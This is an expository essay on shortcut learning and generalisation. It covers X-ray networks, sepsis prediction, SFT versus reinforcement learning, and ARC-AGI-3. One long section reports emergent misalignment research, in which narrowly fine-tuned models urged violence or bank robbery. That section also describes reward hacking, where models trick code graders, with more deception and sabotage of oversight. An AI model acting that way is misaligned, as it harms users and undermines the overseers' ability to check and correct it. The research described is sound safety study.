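Some shortcuts improve a model's score so much that the model will almost certainly learn them. For example, doctors often draw on the skin around a lesion that they believe is cancerous, so a network trained on photographs of lesions can gain accuracy by detecting the ink. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that models also fail when a bad rule scores no better in training than a good one. They call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on the usual test. Which of these models it produces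 may depend on something as arbitrary as the random numbers that set the starting weights.

Suppose two scan classifiers each make 50 mistakes on 1,000 test scans, of which only 20 are blurred. The first gets two of the blurred scans wrong and the second gets 12 wrong. Their test scores are the same, but at a hospital where 70% of scans are blurred, the first would have an error rate of about 8% and the second about 43%.

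D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, then gave them stress tests, which check behaviour that the usual test leaves out. In each field, models with nearly equal scores on the usual test behaved differently under stress. The Dreyfuses had argued in 1992 that this could happen. But if some of these models are sound, developers can use stress tests to find them, provided they think of the right tests.

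### How a network can recognise the hospital instead of the disease

The tank story was probably a legend, but Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented a real case like it in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained one network on NIH scans, one on Mount Sinai scans and one on both, and kept the Indiana scans for testing.

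They measured accuracy by the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai scans had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from those sources, but only 0.815 on scans from Indiana. The networks trained on a single source declined less in Indiana. The NIH network fell from 0.750 to 0.725 and the Mount Sinai network from 0.802 to 0.756, but these differences could be due to chance. Both did clearly worse on scans from the other's source, with AUCs of about 0.7.

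The combined network's high score came partly from identifying where a scan was taken. About 34% of the Mount Sinai scans showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH scans. The scans also looked different. Technicians place a small metal token in the corner of an X-ray to mark left or right, and the hospitals used different tokens and processed their images differently. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai scans. Most small regions of an image were enough to identify the source, even without the token.

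Scans with a Mount Sinai token are far more likely than others to show pneumonia. During training, the network can therefore lower its average loss by changing its weights to raise the pneumonia score of every scan with the token, without learning anything about lungs.

To see how far this shortcut could go, Zech and colleagues ranked the scans by hospital alone and got an AUC of 0.861. About 92% of the pneumonia scans in the combined test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the scans without pneumonia came from the NIH. In a random pair with one scan of each kind, the chance that the pneumonia scan is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH is 0.92 × 0.80, or about 73%, in which case ranking by hospital puts them in the right order. In another 25% of pairs, both scans come from the same place, and the ranking is right half the time. Together these add up to about 0.86.

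The combined test exaggerated the network's skill, so the fall from 0.931 to 0.815 doesn't mean that it became worse at reading X-rays in Indiana. When Zech and colleagues tested it on Mount Sinai and NIH scans separately, so that identifying the hospital couldn't help, its AUCs were only 0.805 and 0.733. Its Indiana score was the highest of the three networks, which might mean that training on two sources helped, but only 39 of the Indiana scans showed pneumonia, too few to be sure.

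Zech and colleagues isolated the shortcut in a second experiment. They assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each source, with pneumonia in 5% of every group, and changed only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the sources.

| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUC on new scans from the same sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| NIH 9%, Mount Sinai 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
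| NIH 9.9%, Mount Sinai 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The networks ranked in the opposite order in Indiana from their order on the usual test. Each Indiana score is uncertain, but a developer who chose the network with the best score on the usual test would have chosen the one that scored lowest in Indiana.

Keeping a model at one hospital would not necessarily solve the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish emergency department scans from ward scans every time. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model could have used these differences as another shortcut for predicting it. The researchers noticed the reversed images only when they looked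 through the scans.

### COVID-19 and the limits of testing elsewhere

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers built networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays. They had few positive scans, so they often took those from one collection and the negative scans from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) call this near worst-case confounding, because any difference between the collections then predicts the diagnosis perfectly. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a system can then learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

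DeGrave and colleagues copied the approach. Their first dataset combined 112,120 negative scans from the NIH with 408 positive ones, mostly from figures in scientific papers. Their second had 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive scans from the same region of Spain, and they expected it to contain fewer shortcuts. Models trained on either dataset had an AUC above 0.99 on new scans from the same dataset and between 0.70 and 0.76 on scans from the other. Simpler networks did no better, and counting as positive only the scans where a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 did not help either.

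The researchers then looked for the cues the networks used. Maps of the most influential pixels often highlighted the letters that mark left and right, which differed in style between the collections. In one test, the researchers swapped these markers between a positive and a negative scan. The network's estimated probability that the negative patient had COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. But its estimate for the positive patient stayed at about 99%, so it also used other cues. Some may have been medical, since another analysis found that networks could detect real changes in the lungs.

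Even a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut. A network can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray, so if more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, it could use sex to improve its accuracy at both without detecting the disease. Zech and colleagues give a more dangerous example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network that learned to detect the tube might do well at every hospital. But it would miss untreated collapsed lungs, and those patients need the diagnosis most.

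Better data can remove particular shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports finding telltale differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative COVID-19 scans in a popular collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain other shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, from 2025, still treats shortcuts as an obstacle to using such models and warns that adding data does not necessarily help.

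### Whether better and broader models cope better

Test scores usually help predict performance elsewhere, although the pneumonia experiment might suggest otherwise. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared models on everyday photographs, satellite images and pictures of wildlife. Models that did better on the usual test also did better under new conditions, and the relation was close to a straight line. It held for different kinds of network, amounts of data and lengths of training. The exceptions included a medical dataset of tissue images from several hospitals.

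Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that the relation can reverse when training data contain wrong labels and many irrelevant features. Hospital data often have both. For instance, Zech and colleagues' labels came partly from software that read radiologists' reports. Their five experimental groups show the same kind of reversal.

The straight line shows whether a model performs unusually well in new conditions or is just better in general. Suppose that earlier models with 70% accuracy on ordinary photographs score 50% on unusual ones, and that each extra point on ordinary photographs comes with 1.2 extra points on unusual ones. A new model with 75% accuracy on ordinary photographs should then score 50 + 5 × 1.2 = 56% on unusual ones. If it scores 66%, it has ten points of **effective robustness**, the amount by which a model's score is above the line.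 A score of 56% would mean it has none, although it is still better than the earlier models.

OpenAI's image model CLIP was far above the line. In 2021 Radford and colleagues trained it on 400 million pictures from the internet and their captions. CLIP labels a photograph by picking the description that matches it best, so it needs no training on the set of labels. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, it scored 76.2%, the same as ResNet-101, an older network trained on ImageNet. On photographs of household objects in odd positions and places, CLIP scored 72.3% and ResNet-101 scored 32.6%. If ResNet-101 is typical of its kind, CLIP's effective robustness on those photographs was about 40 points.

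CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, including its use of captions and the amount of training data. Fang and colleagues tested these differences separately in 2022 and concluded that the variety of the training images was the main cause of CLIP's better performance in new conditions. This strongly supports the view that broad training helps. It doesn't show that CLIP could handle conditions unlike anything in its training, because its training images came from the internet, which contains pictures of most things in most positions. CLIP could perform poorly where it had seen few examples. It recognised only 88% of handwritten digits in a standard test, worse than a very simple model trained for the task.

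In medicine, varied training data has to break the link between the misleading cue and the answer. Zech and colleagues trained a combined network on data from two sources, but one source had far more pneumonia than the other, so the source became a new shortcut. The shortcut no longer helped when both sources had the same rate of pneumonia.

### Retraining at each hospital

The Epic Sepsis Model is a program that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The US software company Epic Systems sold it to hundreds of hospitals. The first version was a weighted formula and the second combines many decision trees, so neither is a deep-learning system. But hospitals have tested the model in use on a scale that few neural networks can match, and any model trained on one task could have the same problems.

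Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the model and had not received timely antibiotics from their doctors.

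Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the gap reflects differences in how the model was evaluated as well as the move to a new hospital. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and counted it as starting when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and doctors sometimes miss it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, a shortcut much like the ink around a skin lesion, because a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection.

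In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which used a different definition of sepsis and which hospitals could retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it first. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86, and it performed better than the first version at every site.

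This is good evidence that a developer can correct a failed model. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from local retraining, because the new version also had a better method and a better target, and no site used it without retraining. The retraining happened once, before use, so the result is better evidence for repeated specialisation than for learning on the job.

The four sites still differed a great deal. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. At the thresholds that catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. If Michigan copied Emory's setting, it would miss many more patients. Hospitals also cannot rely on the model in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study left out 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. A hospital can manage these weaknesses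 if it tests the model on its own patients and has nurses check the alerts, as the engineers recommend.

### A general system with written cases

Unlike models built for one disease, Microsoft's MAI-DxO runs a general language model in several roles, such as proposing diagnoses, choosing tests and looking for inconsistencies. It starts with a short description of a patient and has to request all other information.

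*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced that Microsoft's MAI-DxO could diagnose up to 85% of a set of difficult published cases. The 21 physicians in that study averaged 20%, but they were not allowed to look anything up, according to Today Headline's *Microsoft AI diagnoses complex medical cases with 85% accuracy, study finds*. Microsoft's larger study, published in *Science* in October 2026, made a fairer comparison. MAI-DxO was right in 83.2% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians with reference materials, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. KultureGeek's *MAI-DxO* (2026) gives the physicians' score without references as 22%. On 325 emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. The tests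 it ordered would have cost a third to a half as much as those the physicians ordered.

These are large differences, and the task was more realistic than a multiple-choice exam. The study measured the ability to choose well with incomplete information, which matters because a doctor who orders the wrong test first may never get the crucial clue. The emergency cases also make it unlikely that MAI-DxO is good only at the rare diseases that medical journals tend to feature.

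However, neither the system nor the physicians saw a patient. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), another AI agent answered their questions from the case record and could invent a plausible answer when the record had none. A real patient may forget a symptom, or mention the important one only when leaving. The record also contains what earlier clinicians thought worth writing down, so it already reflects some of their skill at noticing.

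The choice of cases matters too. The emergency set included only admitted patients with a clear complaint and a final diagnosis, and left out those who went straight to intensive care. The journal cases included no one who was healthy or only mildly ill, so they can't show how often the system would diagnose a disease the patient doesn't have. When clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records, they corrected the official diagnosis in 13. Such errors would lower both the AI's and the physicians' scores, so they probably don't explain the difference between the two.

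MAI-DxO's results show how much a broadly trained model can learn about medicine, but they are weak evidence about the problem that made the X-ray networks fail. Written findings contain no metal tokens or reversed colours, because a person has already interpreted the scan. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to the system directly and physicians will assess them independently. The study will test the system on people instead of records, but results from one hospital cannot show whether its accuracy would carry over to others.

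So far, the best evidence that broader training data reduces shortcut learning comes from ordinary photographs, where CLIP eliminated most of the accuracy drop that earlier networks showed in some unfamiliar conditions. There is less reason to expect the same improvement in hospitals, because their equipment, patients and records differ in ways that internet data may not cover. Training on data from more hospitals helps only if it stops those differences from predicting the diagnosis. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model still needs to test it on its own patients, however broad the model's training.

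## What narrow training does to a general model

A hospital or law firm that adapts a general model to its own work usually wants one new skill and no other changes. Experiments since 2025 have had three outcomes: the skill worked only under the training conditions, it improved the model's performance on other tasks, or the training changed how the model behaved on unrelated subjects.

Most of these experiments use either reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to reproduce answers that a person or another model wrote.

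### Learning a rule or memorising answers

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a small model that reads text and images. One task was a card game in which the model had to make 24 from four cards, using each card once. During training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as stated in the instructions. The other task was to follow a route through a city. The model trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right" in the test.

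The researchers also changed what the model saw between training and testing, from black cards to red ones and from New York streets to those of other cities. Each comparison began with a model that had already had some SFT, and both methods then used the same amount of computing.

| Test condition | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, new card values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
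| Navigation, new direction words | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Card game, new card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

More SFT made the model worse in every new condition. With new direction words, the model lost almost all of an ability it had started with, as measured by the share of individual steps it got right. Reinforcement learning improved the model in every new condition, although it still failed 85% of the hands with new card values.

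Reinforcement learning also depended on a suitable starting model. When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, every run failed because the model rambled and the checking program could not find an answer to grade. When they started from a model with too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore its ability to handle new rules.

Later work has qualified the claim in the paper's title. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reproduced the failure and suggested that it came from using one fixed prompt template throughout training. If the rule never changes, a model can score well without reading it, so the fixed wording provides a shortcut much like the metal tokens on the hospital X-rays. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for the cause in the data and tries to narrow the gap between SFT and RL by filtering the SFT examples.

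*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a very simple model, that SFT generalizes to new problems if its examples cover the methods those problems require well enough. Reinforcement learning doesn't need this coverage to generalize in that model. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore seems real, but developers can probably remove much of SFT's weakness by varying the examples.

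### Whether practice in mathematics improves other work

Amodei expects skills to carry over from mathematics to many other kinds of work, whereas Sutskever compares models to a student who has practised for one kind of competition. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those with high mathematics scores had not made similar gains elsewhere. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better, but they also differed from the others in size, design and training data.

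Huan and colleagues isolated the effect of the training method by training Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion weights, only on mathematics. They used the same problems for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. For SFT they trained the model on correct solutions from a larger model, and for reinforcement learning they rewarded correct final answers.

| Test | Before training (%) | After SFT (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
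|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

SFT and reinforcement learning both improved the model's scores in mathematics and planning. But SFT made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions, while reinforcement learning lowered none of these scores. This supports Amodei's view that practice on checkable tasks can improve performance on other tasks. The benefit was uneven, though, and scores on medical questions rose by only 2.6 points.

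Planning scores rose so much that the gain probably doesn't reflect planning skill alone. A pretrained model often fails to give its answer in a usable form, and either kind of training could correct that. Some of the apparent transfer may therefore be an ability the model already had but didn't show on the test before training.

Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning does less damage than SFT because it changes the model less. The model's next-token predictions stayed closer to the original's after reinforcement learning, and the words that shifted most were logical connectives such as "but" and "so". SFT also shifted many words unrelated to the task. Another of their measures fits this explanation less well. On tests that need little reasoning, the model's internal activity moved by an average of 36.9 units after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after SFT, although the SFT model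 did far worse on those tests.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds anything new

If reinforcement learning changes a model so little, perhaps it only makes the model use its existing abilities more consistently. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, reached this conclusion using **pass@k**, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is:

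**pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ**

Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves the easier one in 30% of attempts and the harder one in 2%. Its pass@1 is the average, 16%. In 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve the easier problem, and it has a 99.4% chance of solving the harder one, so its pass@256 is nearly 100%. Training then raises its success rate on the easier problem to 90% but lowers it on the harder one to zero. Its pass@1 rises to 45%, which makes it much better for someone who asks once, but its pass@256 falls to 50% because it can no longer solve the harder problem.

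Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one training run, the share of problems solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. On the Minerva mathematics test, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts before reinforcement learning than after it. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' success. The researchers read the reasoning for 25 school problems that one model had rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

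SFT on a stronger model's solutions (distillation) did raise pass@k at every number of attempts. So although SFT did more damage in the experiments by Chu and Huan, it can give a model methods it would not have found by itself.

Reinforcement learning may make a model lose rare solutions by chance. A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts has an 85% chance of failing its first eight attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training can then commit the model to a wrong approach before the right one appears, and that these losses should occur mainly on problems the model rarely solves.

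Other researchers dispute that reinforcement learning adds nothing. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems instead of the average. During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve others. The average can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve new problems. But 256 failures don't prove that a problem was impossible for the original model, because a model that solves it once in 1,000 attempts would fail all 256 about 77% of the time.

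*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will complete the solution in about 0.08% of attempts. If training raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will succeed in about 36% of attempts. The model can now often solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

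The dispute continues. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed what models wrote but not how they represented arithmetic errors internally, though arithmetic is only one kind of reasoning. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that reinforcement learning improves skills at which a model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the limit of its competence. Yue and colleagues suggested that longer training and more interaction with an environment might change their result. They tested fairly small models, so their findings do not establish a limit for the much larger systems that have since solved famous open problems.

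For most professional work, pass@1 matters more than pass@256, because a client wants one good contract and no program can pick the best of 256 drafts. But a solution the model lost in training could matter in an unusual case where the standard approach fails.

### When a bad habit spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect Betley's team called emergent misalignment. It suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and called for the eradication of humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

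The best-known figure for the effect is high because of how the team chose the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the team had picked for their interesting results. On 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is still surprising given that the training used only code.

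*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls that Betley's team used. Models trained to write secure code for the same requests did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Because the insecure code was identical, its flaws alone could not explain the broad misalignment. Betley's team suggested that an innocent request gives the bad code an explanation other than malice.

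Dubiński and colleagues later found misalignment that this control had not revealed. They worded the test questions like the training requests, for example by noting that the user was preparing materials for a class. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code requested for teaching gave misaligned answers to 7.1% of these questions, compared with almost none in ordinary wording. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%.

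Mixing in harmless data can conceal the problem in the same way. GPT-4o models trained on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in ordinary tests. When asked to answer as a Python string, they gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip.

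### How common the effect is

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects instead of bad code. When a user needed money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice told them to rob a bank.

But many models resist this effect. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only the two largest chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned both times. Asked to complete a sentence about being betrayed by someone it trusted, the version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun, while the version trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship.

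In the affected runs, models had learned 93% of the coding task on average before the misalignment appeared. Stopping at that point prevented it in five of seven runs while keeping at least 90% of the skill. Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models misaligned, and stopping early could not prevent this while keeping at least 90% of the skill. However, the models learned some of this misalignment directly from the training, because the test included questions about safety and harm.

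Domingues and colleagues took more care to separate direct learning from spread. They trained eight open models on 13 sets of examples, left out test questions from the training subject, and for 12 of the sets also trained models on good answers to the same prompts. They scored each change as a share of the room left for a behaviour to increase:

**score = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)**

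A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, scores 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Qwen3.8's score may be low because the training method reached too little of its unusual network to change its behaviour. Ministral lost nearly seven points of general ability, which could account for some of its bad answers.

Their results don't show the clear link with model size that Schreiber and Goldstein found, but their largest model had only 70 billion weights, and Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only above 200 billion. Scores also depended heavily on the test. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on Betley's eight questions but scored 0.18 for discrimination on the longer test.

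*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in answer length largely explain why a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once. After matching the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign models.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also cause the effect if a model learns to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended, for example by tricking the program that checks its code. Misalignment rose as models learned to hack, but not in runs where they never learned to. Prompts that presented the hacking as acceptable kept misalignment close to the level of models that had never hacked, much as a legitimate request did in Betley's control. Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect from hacking on real coding tasks, with more deception and sabotage of oversight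 but no broad misalignment. Developers who train models on automatically graded tasks therefore have another reason to make the graders hard to fool.

### Why training spreads

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to characters a model learned from its pretraining text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into simpler patterns called features. One feature they labelled a "toxic persona" was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

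They also caused misalignment in o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by rewarding it for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and doesn't describe how a malicious assistant talks, so the model must have learned that earlier. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found related features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Strengthening a single feature caused misalignment in up to 62% of a model's answers.

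Another explanation, proposed in the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is that narrow training erodes a model's safety training. In support of this, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that began better aligned tended to deteriorate more. But Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It showed no general misalignment at first, yet after narrow training it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Since this model had so little safety training to lose, erosion cannot be the whole cause.

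Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar a model's internal activity on each test question was to its activity on the training examples. The closer the match, the more harmful the model's answer tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. This overstates how well they could predict a single answer, because they averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and reported each network's best layer. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also predicted alignment scores from a model's activity before fine-tuning.

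Li and colleagues then changed the form of the training examples without changing their content. Examples written as code caused about half as much misalignment as the same material written as advice. The researchers also identified the pattern of internal activity that went with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code, and removed that pattern from a model trained on bad medical advice. The medical model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%, though it should have fallen if one evil persona controlled both models.

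The model may have several personas that different cues bring out, but these results rule out a single evil persona that is either on or off. The model could have learned the personas in pretraining, and how closely a prompt resembles the fine-tuning examples could determine when it adopts one. That would also explain why the model trained on poisonous fish recipes gave harmful answers to a question about a fishing trip.

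On any of these accounts, the effect of narrow training depends on what the model already represents. A scan classifier trained on wrong labels would misread scans, but it has no representation of people for the training to change. A general model has learned about villains, planning and programming before fine-tuning, so a few thousand narrow examples can have broad effects by altering how it uses all of that knowledge.

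This complicates the plan to specialise a general model in stages. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its own contracts would need to test it on other work, with some of the tests formatted like its contracts. A model retrained to correct bad behaviour needs the same tests. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour on their test questions with about 200 harmless examples. But after Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 harmless conversations, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task, about ten times as often as when the prompt was worded ordinarily.

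## How well systems learn in unfamiliar environments

Fine-tuning gives a model a skill before it starts work. But practitioners also meet situations nobody trained them for, and must work out what is going on from a few observations. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued since 2019 that this ability is the core of intelligence, and he designed a series of tests to measure it.

### Having a skill and acquiring one

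Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, rather than its performance on any particular task. Suppose two clerks code invoices without mistakes, but one learned from 20 examples and the other from 20,000. They would score the same on a test of invoice coding, but if the company changed its accounting system, the first clerk would probably master the new one much sooner.

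Developers can raise a model's skill at almost any checkable task by giving it more practice, so a high score on a familiar task shows little about how fast the model learns. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, therefore defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It argues that the models of early 2026 fell short because they reasoned well only in fields where they already had enough knowledge and where a program could check their answers.

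A test of learning needs tasks that nobody could have practised. The foundation's first two tests used puzzles in which the solver had to infer a pattern from a few grids of coloured squares. The foundation believes that models eventually did well on them partly by training on huge numbers of similar puzzles. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the number 3 for green, although nothing in its instructions linked numbers to colours.

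### Games without instructions

The third test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of squares in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player should have learned from the earlier ones.

The designers used no words, numbers or cultural symbols, such as green for "go", so that players could rely only on basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and things that pursue goals. They also checked for games that were too similar, meaning that a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. The foundation has made 25 games public and keeps the other 110 private for scoring. Most of the private games work differently from the public ones.

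ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that 458 members of the public played the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished, and had one attempt at each game. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one, not that a typical person could finish them all. On the public games, which are easier than the private ones, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played one of the games finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

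The score measures how many actions a system needs, compared with the median among people who completed the same level:

**level score = (human actions / system's actions)²**

If the human figure is 10 actions, a system that also takes 10 scores 100%, and one that takes 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%. One that takes 100 would score 1% by this formula, but in practice it would get nothing, because the foundation stops a system once it has used five times the human number of actions. Without the square, the system that took 20 would score 50%, which the foundation considers too generous to a system that tries everything until something works.

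Each level is weighted by its number, so in a game with five levels, a system that matched people on the first three and failed the rest would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. The foundation also limits the extra credit for beating the human figure. Because that figure leaves out everyone who got stuck, a system that scores 100% has done much better than the average participant.

### From below 1% to 99.9%

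In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains why, using 160 recordings of their games. In one game, Opus 4.7 found within six moves that one key turned a container and another poured paint, but it never used the two together to copy the target picture. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves. In a third, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions with a wrong idea of what clicking did. It happened to work there, as a shortcut works on training data, but it failed on the second level, and the model never recovered.

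OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

A game can take hundreds of turns, and the harness sends the model a new request at each one. With the standard harness, the model loses its hidden reasoning after every turn and keeps only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's tools to preserve that reasoning between requests and to condense the conversation when it grows too long. ARC Prize ran both harnesses with different settings for how much the model should reason before each reply.

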